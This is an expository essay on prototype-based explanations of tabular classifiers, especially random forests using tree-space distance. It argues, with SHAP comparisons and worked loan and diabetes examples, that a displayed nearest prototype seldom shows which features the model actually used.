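# Why prototype-based explanations of tabular classifiers often fail to show users which features matter

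## What a prototype explanation shows and what the user wants to know

In tabular data, each row is one case, such as a patient or a loan applicant, and each column, or feature, is an attribute, such as age or income. After training on rows with known classes, a classifier takes a row and predicts its class, for example "diabetes" or "no diabetes". Many accurate classifiers are black boxes, meaning a person cannot follow how the classifier gets from the input to the predicted class. A random forest, a common example for tabular data, combines the outputs of hundreds of decision trees. Most people can read a single small tree, but nobody can follow hundreds at once.

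Researchers in explainable AI try to give people usable reasons for a tabular classifier's output, and one way is to show an example. A prototype is a row, usually a real one from the training data, that an algorithm selects to represent many similar rows of its class. A nearest-prototype explanation shows the instance, which is the row whose classification needs explaining, beside the prototype closest to it. For example, if the model puts a patient in the class "no diabetes", the explanation shows a typical patient from that class who is similar to this one.

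### From a table to an example

The procedure starts from a distance, a number $d(x,z)$ that is small when the rows $x$ and $z$ are alike. An algorithm then uses the distance to pick the prototypes. Bien and Tibshirani (2011), in *Prototype Selection for Interpretable Classification*, wanted every training row to have a prototype of its own class nearby and no prototype of another class nearby, with as few prototypes as possible overall. They tried the method on 7,291 images of handwritten digits, where it selected many more zeros than ones, because people write a zero in more ways than they write a one. Several later methods for tables solve a plainer problem known as k-medoids. They look for the small set $P$ of rows that minimises the total distance from each of the $n$ training rows to its nearest prototype:

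$$f(P)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\min_{p\in P} d(x_i,p)$$

Once $P$ is fixed, the program computes the distance from the instance to every prototype and shows the user the closest one. Bien and Tibshirani were summarising a data set, so they labelled their prototypes with the true classes. To explain a classifier, one labels the prototypes with the classifier's predicted classes, which makes them examples of the model's behaviour, including its mistakes.

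A set of prototypes can be used to explain a single decision or the model as a whole. A local explanation covers one decision and requires only the prototype nearest to the instance. For a global explanation, the user looks through all the prototypes to get a sense of what kinds of row the model puts in each class. A set that summarizes the model well can still leave a single decision unclear, and it is hardest to tell which columns matter when prototypes are used locally.

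*Alike Parts* (Karolczak and Stefanowski, 2026) uses two rows from a diabetes data set to illustrate what a local explanation shows its user. Both rows belong to the class without diabetes, and "pedigree" is a score for family history.

| | Pregnancies | Glucose | Blood pressure | Skin thickness | Insulin | BMI | Pedigree | Age |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instance | 6 | 102 | 82 | 0 | 0 | 30.8 | 0.18 | 36 |
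| Nearest prototype | 7 | 62 | 78 | 0 | 0 | 32.6 | 0.39 | 41 |

Skin thickness and insulin match exactly, though the zeros probably mean that nobody measured them. Blood pressure and BMI are close, but the glucose readings are 40 points apart. This comparison doesn't show which of the eight columns influenced the random forest's prediction.

That gap follows from the design. Bien and Tibshirani presented prototypes as a counterpart to methods that reduce the number of variables. Their method reduces the number of rows and keeps every column. Tan, Soloviev and colleagues (2020) proposed in *Tree Space Prototypes* to present similar points "rather than explaining which features led to a certain class being predicted".

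### Distances on raw columns and distances from the model

The choice of distance determines which row the user sees. The obvious choice is a distance on the raw columns, such as Euclidean distance, which squares the difference in each column, adds the squares and takes the square root. This distance depends on the columns' units. Suppose two loan applicants differ by 1,000 euros in income and 5 years in age. If income is measured in euros, their distance is about 1,000, and age contributes almost nothing. If income is measured in thousands of euros, the distance is about 5.1, and age contributes nearly all of it. Changing a column's units can therefore change which prototype is nearest. Columns that hold categories, such as occupation, also have no natural difference to square.

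A deeper objection is that a raw distance does not depend on the model. Tan and colleagues argued that a distance fit for explaining a classifier should reflect both its predictions and how it used the features to reach them. For a random forest, the standard candidate is tree-space distance, which is one minus the share of trees in which two rows end in the same leaf. For a neural network, it can be the distance between the network's internal representations of the two rows. An earlier workshop version, *Tree Space Prototypes* (Tan, Hooker and Wells, 2016), lists as practical advantages that the forest-based measure accepts categorical columns and does not change when a numeric column is rescaled. It also points out that neighbourhoods under this measure stretch along columns that matter less to the outcome and shrink along those that matter more.

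A model-derived distance depends on which columns matter to the model, but the user cannot recover that information because the distance compresses all the columns into one number. This kind of distance also makes the displayed row harder to interpret. A prototype that is close in raw distance has similar values in most columns, whereas two rows can be close in model-derived distance with quite different values if the model treats them alike. The match in the diabetes table came from a tree-space distance, which is how a patient with a glucose reading of 62 could be the nearest prototype for one with a reading of 102.

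### Three questions about the columns

A user comparing a row with its prototype can ask which columns have similar values, which columns the model used for this prediction, and which columns matter in the real world. Each answer is a list of column names, so the three are easy to confuse, but a column on one list may be missing from either of the others.

Two patients may have the same age while the model ignores age. A model may rely heavily on glucose and still treat values of 62 and 102 as equivalent if all its thresholds lie above 102, so glucose can be decisive even when two patients' values differ. A feature may matter to health but not be used by the model. A model may also rely on a feature that has no bearing on the outcome, such as a record number that happens to correlate with the class in the training data. Users have the most reason to want an explanation in this last case,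 where judging by general knowledge would mislead them.

A prototype explanation shows which examples a case resembles, but someone who asks why a classifier reached its decision wants to know which features it used. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, use two people to illustrate the difference between explaining a model and learning about the world. An applicant rejected by a bank wants to know which features the bank's model used, since those are what the applicant would have to change. A cancer biologist who fits a model to gene measurements cares little about the model itself and wants to find the genes that affect the disease. The user of a prototype explanation is in the applicant's position, so the test of the explanation is whether it identifies the features that the model used.

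### Feature importance scores and SHAP

Another family of methods addresses that question directly. A feature importance score is a number that measures how much one feature contributed to one prediction. The best-known way to compute such scores is SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. In SHAP the columns are the players and the model's output is the payoff. Let $N$ be the set of all $d$ columns, and let $v(S)$ be the model's expected output when only the columns in $S$ are known. The score of column $i$ is

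$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

The bracketed term is the change in output when column $i$ joins the columns already known. The fraction in front is the probability that exactly the columns in $S$ come before $i$ if we reveal the columns in random order. The score is the average of this change over all possible orders. The scores of all the columns add up to the prediction for the instance minus the base value, which is the expected output when no column is known.

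Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, work through the smallest interesting case, the function $f(x_1,x_2)=x_1x_2$ at the point $(1,1)$. One can read it as a toy medical model. Let $x_1=1$ if glucose is high and $x_2=1$ if BMI is high, so that the model outputs 1, a warning, only when both are high. The patient has both. For unknown columns, take the values of a reference patient who has neither, $(0,0)$. Then

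$$v(\varnothing)=0,\quad v(\{1\})=0,\quad v(\{2\})=0,\quad v(\{1,2\})=1$$

With two columns both weights equal one half, and glucose receives

$$\phi_1=\tfrac12\,[v(\{1\})-v(\varnothing)]+\tfrac12\,[v(\{1,2\})-v(\{2\})]=\tfrac12\,(0-0)+\tfrac12\,(1-0)=\tfrac12$$

The same steps give BMI a score of one half, and the two scores add up to the output of 1. If the model and the patient stay the same but the reference changes to somebody with high glucose and normal BMI, $(1,0)$, the output is 1 whenever BMI is known and 0 otherwise, so glucose scores 0 and BMI scores 1. Neither result is wrong. They differ because the first compares the patient with somebody who has neither condition, while the second uses somebody who already has high glucose.

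SHAP scores can describe either the model or the world, depending on how the columns outside $S$ are filled in. Interventional SHAP fills them in without regard to the known columns, while observational SHAP uses values that tend to accompany the known ones. Chen and colleagues trained a linear model on survey data from 25,535 people to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, leaving out BMI. BMI had an interventional score of zero but a nonzero observational score, because it is correlated with columns that the model did use.

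They then tested the two versions on the applicant's problem, with a model of loan default. For each applicant, they ranked the columns by score and set up to ten of them, one after another, to the average value. The predicted risk fell much further when they followed the interventional ranking. The observational version did better on the biologist's problem, where they had simulated a drug response from 40 of 1,000 genes and so knew which genes mattered. The interventional version is better for a user who wants to know what the model used, but it breaks the links between columns and so evaluates the model on combinations of values that may never occur.

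Importance scores therefore answer the user's question directly, but they depend on assumptions the user rarely sees. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six scoring methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Any method that uses scores to mark the important columns of a prototype is subject to the same uncertainty. It also has to compute the scores, and the exact formula requires $2^d$ values of $v$, though a much faster exact algorithm exists for forests and other tree ensembles.

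### Why use examples at all

In the position paper *Overlooked and Underutilized*, Karolczak and Stefanowski (2026) argue against replacing prototypes with importance scores for lay readers, even if scores address the question about columns and prototypes do not. They say that to use a ranked list of dozens of signed numbers, people must weigh competing quantities and understand how the numbers arose. They also cite experiments with poor results for feature-based explanations. In one, people who could see a model's workings were worse at noticing its errors than people who saw only a black box. In another, adding importance scores did not improve the joint performance of people and AI, and it led people to accept wrong predictions.

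They argue that examples fit the way people already think. They draw on the psychologist Eleanor Rosch, whose work suggested that people judge whether something belongs to a category by comparing it with a typical member, so a robin seems a better example of a bird than an ostrich. They also draw on Daniel Kahneman's distinction between fast, intuitive thinking and slow, deliberate thinking, since recognising a familiar kind of case is fast. If the prototype clashes with the user's own picture of the class, they expect the user to look more closely, and the user can then turn to importance scores. They want prototypes to supplement these scores.

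The argument is plausible, but there is little evidence for it on tabular data. Karolczak and Stefanowski concede that the cognitive benefits remain "largely unproven" in applied settings. To support the claim that users generally prefer examples, they cite a user study that covered images, text and audio. A person can take in a picture of a bird at once but has to read a table row column by column, and Karolczak and Stefanowski acknowledge that a row with 500 columns overwhelms working memory. Their preferred remedy is the prototypical part, a prototype made of a few features with their values or ranges.

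The psychology is also not settled enough to support the argument. In *Principles of Categorization* (1978), Rosch cautioned that the principles were not a model of how adults mentally categorise things. A rival account, exemplar theory, holds that people compare a new thing with many remembered instances and form no central summary. That would still favour explaining with examples, but perhaps not with a single typical one. Later research put more weight on how context and a person's goals affect which similarities matter. A doctor who knows which differences matter for diabetes can easily compare two patients' rows in a table, but cannot tell from those rows which differences the random forest ignored.

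## Prototypes drawn from a random forest

Following a row through the trees of a random forest can show which differences the forest ignores. Each tree is a series of yes-or-no tests on single columns, such as whether the debt ratio is above 0.50. A row starts at the top, takes the branch that matches its value at each test, and ends in a leaf, which assigns it a class. The training algorithm picks each test to split the rows into two groups with as little mixing of classes as possible.

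A tree grown this way tends to fit its training rows too closely. A forest reduces this problem by combining many trees, which differ because each one trains on a random sample of the rows and each test can use only a random subset of the columns. In the statistician Leo Breiman's original design, every tree casts one vote and the majority decides. The Python library scikit-learn averages the trees' class probabilities instead. In both versions, the errors of single trees can cancel out. However, combining many trees makes the model large. In TensorFlow's tutorial *Proximities and Prototypes with Random Forests*, a forest of 1,000 trees trained on 14 columns of census data has 1,262,362 nodes, counting tests and leaves.

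A forest of four trees is small enough to work through by hand. Suppose a bank records each applicant's income in thousands of euros, debt ratio, years in the current job and age. Applicant $x$ and the prototype $p$, a refused applicant from the training data, are both 41 and have been in their jobs for 6 years. Applicant $x$ has an income of 42 and a debt ratio of 0.55, while $p$ has an income of 58 and a debt ratio of 0.90.

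| | Refuses if | Vote on $x$ | Vote on $p$ | Same leaf |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree 1 | debt ratio above 0.50 | refuse | refuse | yes |
| Tree 2 | debt ratio above 0.50 and income below 60 | refuse | refuse | yes |
| Tree 3 | debt ratio above 0.45 | refuse | refuse | yes |
| Tree 4 | income below 50 | refuse | accept | no |

All four trees vote to refuse $x$ and three vote to refuse $p$, so the forest refuses both.

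### Counting shared leaves

Tree-space distance builds on a measure that Breiman proposed, the proximity of two rows. Let $T$ be the number of trees and $\ell_t(x)$ the leaf that $x$ reaches in tree $t$. Then

$$\mathrm{prox}(x,z)=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbf{1}\bigl[\ell_t(x)=\ell_t(z)\bigr],\qquad d(x,z)=1-\mathrm{prox}(x,z)$$

where the bold 1 stands for one if the two leaves are the same and zero otherwise. Applicants $x$ and $p$ share a leaf in three trees of four, so their proximity is 0.75 and their distance 0.25.

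Sharing a leaf is a stricter condition than getting the same vote. Tree 2 accepts applicants with a debt ratio of 0.50 or less, and those with a higher ratio if their income is at least 60. These two groups fall in separate leaves, so two applicants can get the same vote without matching.

The distance also limits how far apart the forest's outputs can be. Let $v(x)$ be the share of trees that vote to refuse $x$. Two rows in the same leaf get the same vote from that tree, so only the trees that separate them can make their totals differ, and

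$$|v(x)-v(z)|\le d(x,z)$$

In the example, $v(x)=1$ and $v(p)=0.75$, a difference of exactly 0.25. If a forest refuses somebody with 80% of the votes, it must also refuse every row at a distance below 0.3. Rows with similar vote shares are not necessarily close, however, because two rows can get equal shares without sharing a leaf. TensorFlow's tutorial maps the census rows so that those with high proximity lie close together. Several separate clusters have the same label, and the tutorial takes this to mean that the model has "different reasons" for each.

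The plain formula above obeys the triangle inequality, although Tan and colleagues warn that the distance can break it. Under this rule, a detour from row $a$ to row $c$ through a third row $b$ is never shorter than the direct route. If a tree puts $a$ and $c$ in different leaves, $b$ cannot share a leaf with both, so that tree also adds to the length of the detour. The distance between two different rows is zero when they reach the same leaf in every tree.

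Aumon, Wolf and colleagues (2026) explain in *Revisiting Forest Proximities via Sparse Leaf-Incidence Kernels* that two rows in the same leaf have followed the same path of tests but may still differ in columns that are uninformative for the task. The rows can also differ in a column that the tests use, as long as no threshold lies between the two values.

In real forests, most pairs of rows are far apart. Among six test rows in TensorFlow's tutorial, 13 of the 15 pairs share no leaf in any of the 1,000 trees, and the closest pair shares a leaf in 53 trees. Depth is the main cause, since a deeper tree has more leaves and two rows are less likely to land in the same one. In Tan and colleagues' experiments, trees grew to an average depth of about 7 on a diabetes data set and about 15 on a larger set of hospital patients. A distance of 0.25 is therefore hard to interpret without details of the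 forest, and an instance's nearest prototype may share a leaf with it in only a minority of the trees.

### Giving trees different weights

Tan and colleagues extended the distance to gradient-boosted trees. Boosting adds trees one at a time, each correcting errors that the earlier ones left, so some trees contribute much more to the output than others. They gave each tree the weight

$$w_t=\gamma_t^2\cdot\mathrm{Var}(c_t)$$

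where $c_t$ is the tree's output, the variance is over the training rows, and $\gamma_t$ is the step size, a number by which boosting multiplies the output before adding it to the total. The proximity becomes a weighted share:

$$\mathrm{prox}(x,z)=\frac{\sum_t w_t\,\mathbf{1}\bigl[\ell_t(x)=\ell_t(z)\bigr]}{\sum_t w_t}$$

If a model has two trees with equal step sizes, and the first tree's outputs spread three times as widely as the second's, the weights are 9 to 1. Two rows that share a leaf only in the first tree then have a proximity of 0.9, whereas the unweighted formula would give 0.5.

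Other versions of proximity correct for a side effect of training. Trees in a forest usually grow until each leaf holds training rows of only one class. Two training rows of different classes therefore almost never share a leaf in a tree trained on both, and the plain proximity exaggerates the gap between the classes. One remedy is to count only the trees whose random samples contained neither row. Rhodes, Cutler and Moon (2022) argued in *Geometry- and Accuracy-Preserving Random Forest Proximities* that existing definitions did not accurately reflect what the forest had learned, and designed a replacement called RF-GAP. If the training rows vote on a row's class, weighted by their RF-GAP proximity to it, the result is exactly the forest's prediction from the trees that did not train on that row.

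Choosing prototypes by forest distance instead of Euclidean distance has helped a good deal, but refining the forest distance has made little difference so far. Yampolsky, Desai and colleagues (2024), in *Case-based Explainability for Random Forest*, selected k-medoids prototypes on five data sets with four distances and used the nearest prototype to predict the class of each test row. They scored the predictions by F1, which combines the share of rows assigned to a class that belong there with the share of the class's rows that were found. The average was 0.68 with Euclidean distance and 0.78 with both the plain forest distance and RF-GAP.

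### Choosing the rows to show

Breiman and his collaborator Adele Cutler had their own method for building prototypes, which *RFX-Fuse* (2026) quotes. For each class, the program finds the row with the most members of that class among its $k$ nearest neighbours by proximity. The prototype takes the median of each column over those neighbours, and the program also reports the 25th and 75th percentiles. The program repeats the search for a second prototype, leaving out the rows it has already used. Each prototype is an artificial row, and its combination of values may not occur in any real row.

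Breiman and Cutler meant their prototypes to show "how the variables relate to the classification", and the percentiles help somewhat with that. If the neighbours of a refused applicant all have high debt but range widely in age, debt seems more likely than age to be the reason the forest groups them together. This is only a hint, because neighbours may also be close in age just because age is correlated with debt in the data. Methods that display a single real row don't provide even this hint, because they don't show how much each feature varies among the neighbours.

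Tan and colleagues looked for the set $P$ of $k$ training rows with the lowest k-medoids total $f(P)$, counting for each training row only the distance to the nearest prototype of its own class. Checking every possible set is feasible only for very small tables, and no known fast method always finds the best one. Their algorithm, SM-A, therefore builds the set greedily. It starts with one phantom prototype per class, placed at distance 1 from every row, so the total distance starts at $n$, the number of training rows. At each step it tries every training row as the next prototype and keeps the one that lowers the total most, until it has $k$. Each new prototype can come from any class, so a varied class can end up with more prototypes than a uniform one. Tan and colleagues give the example of a disease that affects many types of people but spares one type, so the sick need more prototypes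 than the healthy.

The greedy method comes with a guarantee because its gains diminish: a given row never lowers the total by more when it joins a larger set than when it joins a smaller one. For any objective of this kind, greedy selection achieves at least $1-1/e$, or about 63%, of the best possible reduction:

$$n-f(P_{\text{greedy}})\;\ge\;\Bigl(1-\frac1e\Bigr)\bigl(n-f(P_{\text{best}})\bigr)$$

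Suppose that, for 1,000 training rows, the best set of ten prototypes would reduce the total distance between rows and their prototypes from 1,000 to 200. SM-A is then guaranteed to reduce it to 494 or lower. The average distance per row would be 0.2 with the best set but could be as high as 0.49 with the set SM-A selects. Greedy selection may do much better in practice, but the guarantee covers only total distance, not the accuracy of the prototypes or how much a user learns from them.

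SM-A runs fastest with a table of the distances between all pairs of training rows, but for a million rows that table has a trillion entries. Aumon and colleagues avoid most of that work by listing the leaves each row reaches and comparing only rows that share at least one leaf. They calculated all the proximities for a million rows of a physics data set in under a minute, using less than 16 gigabytes of memory, so computing the distances is no longer much of an obstacle.

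The user of SM-A still has to choose $k$. Karolczak and Stefanowski (2024), in *A-PETE*, added a rule meant to stop the search once a further prototype adds little. Let $\Delta_k$ be the amount by which the $k$-th prototype lowers the total distance. With two slips in the printed pseudocode corrected, the algorithm stops when

$$\frac{|\Delta_{k-1}-\Delta_k|}{\Delta_k}<\alpha$$

with $\alpha$ normally at 0.05. If successive prototypes lower the total by 120, 70, 50 and 49, the last two gains differ by about 2%, and A-PETE stops at four. The rule compares each gain with the one before it and takes no account of how large the gains are. If a class consists of many separate groups of equal size, every new prototype lowers the total by about the same amount, and the rule can end the search after two prototypes with most of the groups still uncovered.

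### How well the prototypes imitate the forest

A small total distance does not ensure that the prototypes reproduce the forest's decisions. To test whether they do, researchers build a surrogate classifier that gives each test row the label of its nearest prototype. Fidelity is the share of test rows on which the surrogate and the forest agree. The surrogate's rule is simple, but nobody could apply it by hand, because measuring tree-space distance requires sending each new row through the whole forest.

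The early experiments mostly compared the surrogate's predictions with the true classes. Tan and colleagues used balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy within each class so that a large class does not dominate. On their diabetes data, the forest scored 0.72, a surrogate with four SM-A prototypes scored 0.77, and one that used all 460 training rows as prototypes scored 0.67. They concluded that prototypes can capture much of the forest's power and sometimes make a better classifier. But a surrogate that scores higher than the forest must disagree with it on some rows, and for those rows its prototypes explain a decision that the forest did not make.

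Prototypes can also score well without closely matching the images they represent. In another version of their method, Tan and colleagues picked each prototype for the accuracy it added. On images of the handwritten digits 4 and 9, 18 such prototypes scored 0.97, the same as 163 from SM-A. But most of them lay on the border between the two digits, and the average distance from an image to its nearest prototype was 0.61, compared with 0.23 under SM-A. At a distance of 0.61, an image and its prototype share a leaf in only 39% of the trees.

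Karolczak and Stefanowski tested A-PETE on forests of 1,000 trees. They limited SM-A to 20 prototypes, arguing that people cannot make sense of many more. The table shows balanced accuracy on three of their six data sets, with the number of prototypes in brackets. COMPAS is a score that American courts have used to predict whether a defendant will reoffend.

| Data set | Forest | SM-A | A-PETE |
|---|---|---|---|
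| Diabetes | 0.73 | 0.74 (3) | 0.73 (5) |
| Hospital patients | 0.75 | 0.74 (12) | 0.73 (9) |
| COMPAS | 0.66 | 0.30 (20) | 0.32 (23) |

On Diabetes, five prototypes did as well as the forest. The COMPAS result is suspiciously poor. Random guessing would score about 0.50, and reversing every label the surrogate assigned would have scored 0.68, slightly better than the forest. The cause could as easily be a fault in the experiment, such as swapped labels, as a forest that a few rows cannot represent. On a different task built from COMPAS data, Tan and colleagues had found that SM-A and the forest performed about equally, at 0.57 and 0.56.

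The Diabetes result is also weaker evidence than it looks. Karolczak and Stefanowski describe their measure as fidelity, but a forest's fidelity to itself is always 1.00, so the 0.73 in the forest's column must be accuracy on the true classes. Two classifiers can be equally accurate and still make different mistakes. If each is right on 73 of 100 rows and they are never wrong on the same row, they disagree on 54 rows.

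In later papers by the same two researchers, the results depend heavily on the set-up. In *This part looks alike this*, Karolczak and Stefanowski (2025) reported an accuracy on Diabetes of only 0.427 for A-PETE and 0.492 for SM-A, while a simpler method that picks an equal number of prototypes in each class reached 0.739. In *Alike Parts*, they added a feature-importance term to the selection objective, measured fidelity itself, and tuned every method for it. Without the new term, A-PETE agreed with the forest on 90% of the Diabetes test rows and 76% of the rows in a wine-quality data set.

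The same paper compares these figures with simpler imitations of the forest. Logistic regression, which gives each column a single weight, agreed with the forest on 89% of the Diabetes rows, almost as often as the prototypes did. On the wine data it agreed on only 66% of rows, and the prototypes did clearly better. All three prototype methods reached perfect fidelity on a breast cancer data set, meaning that their labels always matched the forest's. But even perfect fidelity is not evidence that a person looking at a prototype can tell which columns produced the label.

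### What the displayed row leaves out

The loan forest shows how little a person can tell. The bank explains its refusal of $x$ by displaying $p$. Add a third applicant, $q$, who looks almost the same as $x$:

| | Income | Debt ratio | Years in job | Age | Votes to refuse | Distance from $x$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x$ | 42 | 0.55 | 6 | 41 | 4 of 4 | 0 |
| $p$ | 58 | 0.90 | 6 | 41 | 3 of 4 | 0.25 |
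| $q$ | 43 | 0.44 | 6 | 41 | 1 of 4 | 0.75 |

No tree in the forest tests age or years in the job, so both applicants could have any values in those columns and the votes would stay the same. But $x$ and $p$ match in both columns, which is the first thing a user comparing them will notice. The user would naturally conclude that the bank turns down 41-year-olds who have been in their jobs for six years. The forest puts the two rows together because of their debt ratios, even though those ratios, 0.55 and 0.90, look like the main reason to doubt the comparison. Trees 1 and 3 test only debt, and in tree 2 both applicants pass the debt test before reaching the income test.

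Applicant $q$ differs from $x$ by 1,000 euros in income and 0.11 in debt ratio, and the forest accepts $q$. The debt ratio of 0.44 is below the thresholds of all three trees that test debt, so $q$ shares a leaf with $x$ only in tree 4, where both have incomes below 50. Euclidean distance on the raw columns would rank $q$ closer to $x$ than $p$ is, and no change of units could reverse that ranking, because $q$ is closer in both of the columns that differ. The forest distance ranks $p$ closer, which is correct as a description of the forest.

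Which row is displayed also depends partly on luck. A refused applicant aged 64 with an income of 55, a debt ratio of 0.51 and 20 years in the job reaches the same leaf as $p$ in all four trees, so the distance between them is zero and either could serve as the prototype for $x$. If the explanation showed the older applicant, the debt ratios would look close and the ages far apart. The user would probably form a different idea of the bank's reasons, even though the forest, the instance and the distance of 0.25 would be unchanged.

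In their 2024 paper, Karolczak and Stefanowski suggest also showing the most similar prototype from another class. If that prototype were $q$, it would help a great deal, because $q$ and $x$ differ only in income and debt, so one or both must account for the different decision. However, another accepted applicant can be just as close to $x$ in tree space. An applicant aged 60 with an income of 90, a debt ratio of 0.47 and 20 years in the job shares only the leaf in tree 3 with $x$, and so is also at a distance of 0.75. That applicant differs from $x$ in every column, so the comparison would not narrow down which features account for the decision.

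The program computed the distance of 0.25 by running both applicants through tests on debt in three trees and on income in two. It ran no tests on age or years in the job. The distance therefore contains information about the features, but the displayed row does not mark the two columns that the forest never tested.

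## Two loan models, one prototype: why a match does not identify the features used

Even a user who knows that the display leaves something out may be unable to work out the relevant columns by comparing the two rows, however carefully. Two models much simpler than the forest show why. Model A refuses everyone whose debt ratio is above 0.50, and Model B refuses everyone whose income is below 60,000 euros. Neither model uses any other column.

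| | Income | Debt ratio | Years in job | Age | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant $x$ | 42 | 0.55 | 6 | 41 | refuse | refuse |
| Prototype $p$ | 58 | 0.90 | 6 | 41 | refuse | refuse |
| $x$ with less debt | 42 | 0.40 | 6 | 41 | accept | refuse |
| $x$ with more income | 65 | 0.55 | 6 | 41 | refuse | accept |

A bank using model A and a bank using model B can both justify refusing $x$ by showing $p$, so the user sees the same two rows either way. If the user names one column as the reason, the answer will be wrong for at least one of the banks. Expertise in lending won't help, because the rows don't reveal which model the bank uses.

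The models differ in the last two rows of the table. Lowering the debt ratio to 0.40 changes only model A's decision, and raising the income to 65 changes only model B's. An applicant who spends two years paying off debt will get the loan from the bank using model A but be refused again by the bank using model B.

A better distance doesn't fix this. *Towards Analogy-Based Explanations in Machine Learning*, a 2020 paper, gives a meaningful measure of similarity as a key prerequisite for explaining by similar cases. Tree-space distance seems to meet this prerequisite because it comes from the model, but here the distance between applicant $x$ and prototype $p$ is zero under both model A and model B. Each model is a tree with a single test, and $x$ and $p$ end in the same leaf of both trees.

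SHAP can distinguish the two models, provided that it compares $x$ with an applicant whom both models accept. If this reference applicant has an income of 70 and a debt ratio of 0.30, and a refusal counts as an output of 1, then debt scores 1 and income 0 under model A, and the scores swap under model B. If $p$ is the reference instead, every column scores zero under both models, because both refuse $x$, $p$ and every mixture of the two rows, which leaves no change in output to divide among the columns.

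The philosopher Nelson Goodman made a more general version of this argument in a 1972 essay, which appeared in French as *Sept restrictions regardant la ressemblance* (2020). Any two things have some property in common, so calling them similar conveys almost nothing until somebody says in what respect. A pilot and a passenger would group the same bags at an airport differently, because the pilot cares about their weight and the passenger about their destination. Goodman added that once the respect is stated, the word "similar" is superfluous. If the first bank tells applicant $x$ that it refuses debt ratios above 0.50, $x$ has the reason and doesn't need to hear about $p$. Goodman accepted that talk of similarity works well enough in ordinary life, where the context usually makes the respect clear, but in a prototype explanation the respect depends on how the model compares cases, which the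 user can't see.

### What a match can rule out

A match gives the user some information, and in a simple case we can count how much. Suppose each row has ten yes/no columns, and the user knows that the model uses exactly one of them, giving one class for "yes" and the other for "no". Suppose also that each prototype is labeled with the class the model gave it. At the start, any of the ten columns could be the one the model uses.

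The user first sees a prototype of the same class that agrees with the instance on eight columns and differs on two. Had the model used either of those two, the rows would have received different classes. That leaves eight candidates. Next comes a prototype of the opposite class, which differs from the instance on three of the eight. The column that the model uses must be one where these two rows differ, so three candidates remain. In symbols, if $C$ is the set of candidates and $D(z)$ the set of columns on which row $z$ differs from the instance, then

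$$C_{\text{new}}=\begin{cases}C\setminus D(z) & \text{if } z \text{ has the same class}\\[2pt] C\cap D(z) & \text{if } z \text{ has the opposite class}\end{cases}$$

A prototype of the same class rules out the columns on which it differs from the instance, so a closer match rules out fewer. One that agrees with the instance on all ten columns rules out none, while one that agrees on only two rules out eight. Nearest-prototype explanations look for the closest match, so under a distance that counts differing columns, they show the same-class prototype that is least informative about which column the model used. Prototypes of the opposite class are more informative when they are closer, and one that differs from the instance in a single column identifies the column the model used.

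The survey *Natural Example-Based Explainability* (2023) describes a pair of examples that fits this count. The counterfactual is the closest row with a different prediction, and the semi-factual is the farthest row with the same prediction. According to the survey, the two are complementary and give insight into the decision boundary, the border between the two predicted classes.

Four suitable rows would always be enough to find the one column out of ten that the model uses. If the columns are numbered from 1 to 10 in four-digit binary, the first row should differ from the instance in exactly the columns whose first digit is 1, the second row in those whose second digit is 1, and so on. If the model uses column 6, which is 0110, the second and third rows get the opposite class and the other two don't, so the four classes give the column's number. Nobody selects prototypes this way, and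 the four rows might not exist in the data. But a varied set of prototypes from both classes can happen to rule out some of the columns.

The count depends heavily on the assumption that the model uses one column. If a model refuses anyone who has high debt or has defaulted before, it will refuse two applicants who have both defaulted, even if only one of them has high debt. The model uses debt, yet two applicants it refuses can differ on it. So a user who doesn't know how many columns the model uses can't rule out a column just because two rows of the same class differ on it.

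An opposite-class prototype is still useful, because at least one of the columns on which it differs from the instance must matter to the model. *Gaining Insight through Case-Based Explanation* (2004), a technical report from Trinity College Dublin, relies on the same inference, provided the data are not noisy. This condition matters if the labels are real outcomes, since two borrowers with identical records may not both repay. If the labels are a fixed model's predictions, identical rows always get the same label, so the inference is safe.

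A same-class match is even less informative when columns are numeric. Two values can be far apart and still fall on the same side of a threshold, so even a user who knows that the model applies one threshold to one column cannot rule out any of the four columns in the loan example. The match only shows that, if the model uses debt, its threshold does not lie between 0.55 and 0.90.

Adding applicant $q$ from the forest example, with an income of 43 and a debt ratio of 0.44, lets the user identify the column model A uses. Model A accepts $q$, who differs from $x$ only in those two columns, which rules out age and years in the job. Applicant $p$ then helps rule out income, because no single threshold can refuse applicants with incomes of 42 and 58 and accept one with 43. The model must therefore use debt ratio, with a threshold somewhere from 0.44 up to 0.55. Model B refuses $q$ like the others,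 so the user still has four candidate columns.

Even this inference from three rows fails if the single-threshold assumption is wrong. The four-tree forest gives $x$, $p$ and $q$ the same classes as model A, even though it also uses income. Real users also have to notice such patterns themselves, in rows with many more than four columns, and experiments are needed to test whether they do.

Karolczak and Stefanowski want prototypes to have a larger role, but they propose using importance scores to identify the features, counterfactuals to probe the decision boundary, and prototypes to show whether the model is working in a region where real data are dense. An instance far from every prototype would be a warning that the prediction is a guess. This use is sensible, but it works better with some distance measures than others. Rows that are close in tree space can have very different feature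 values, so a close match in a forest is weak evidence that the model was trained on many applicants like this one.

### Shared values that count against the prediction

So far, the worst that a matching column could do was to be irrelevant. It can also pull in the wrong direction. Suppose a third model, C, computes a score from debt and years in the job and refuses applicants who score above 2:

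$$\text{score}=10\times\text{debt ratio}-0.5\times\text{years in job}$$

Applicant $x$ scores $5.5-3=2.5$ and $p$ scores $9-3=6$, so the model refuses both. Both have spent exactly six years in the job, which lowered their scores, but a user would probably take this match as part of the reason for the refusals. With eight years in the job, $x$ would have scored 1.5 and got the loan.

In 2004, McSherry raised this problem for case-based reasoning, a branch of AI in which a program solves a new problem by retrieving similar past cases. As Gates, Leake and Wilkerson note in *Cases are King*, McSherry saw that a shared feature may not strengthen a prediction if it counts against the predicted outcome. A standard test problem in the field is to predict whether somebody leaving a pub is over the legal alcohol limit for driving. If the program predicts "over" for a drinker who has eaten a full meal,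 it might show an earlier drinker who had also eaten one and was over the limit. The shared meal is a reason to doubt the prediction, because food slows the absorption of alcohol, even though it makes the two cases look more alike.

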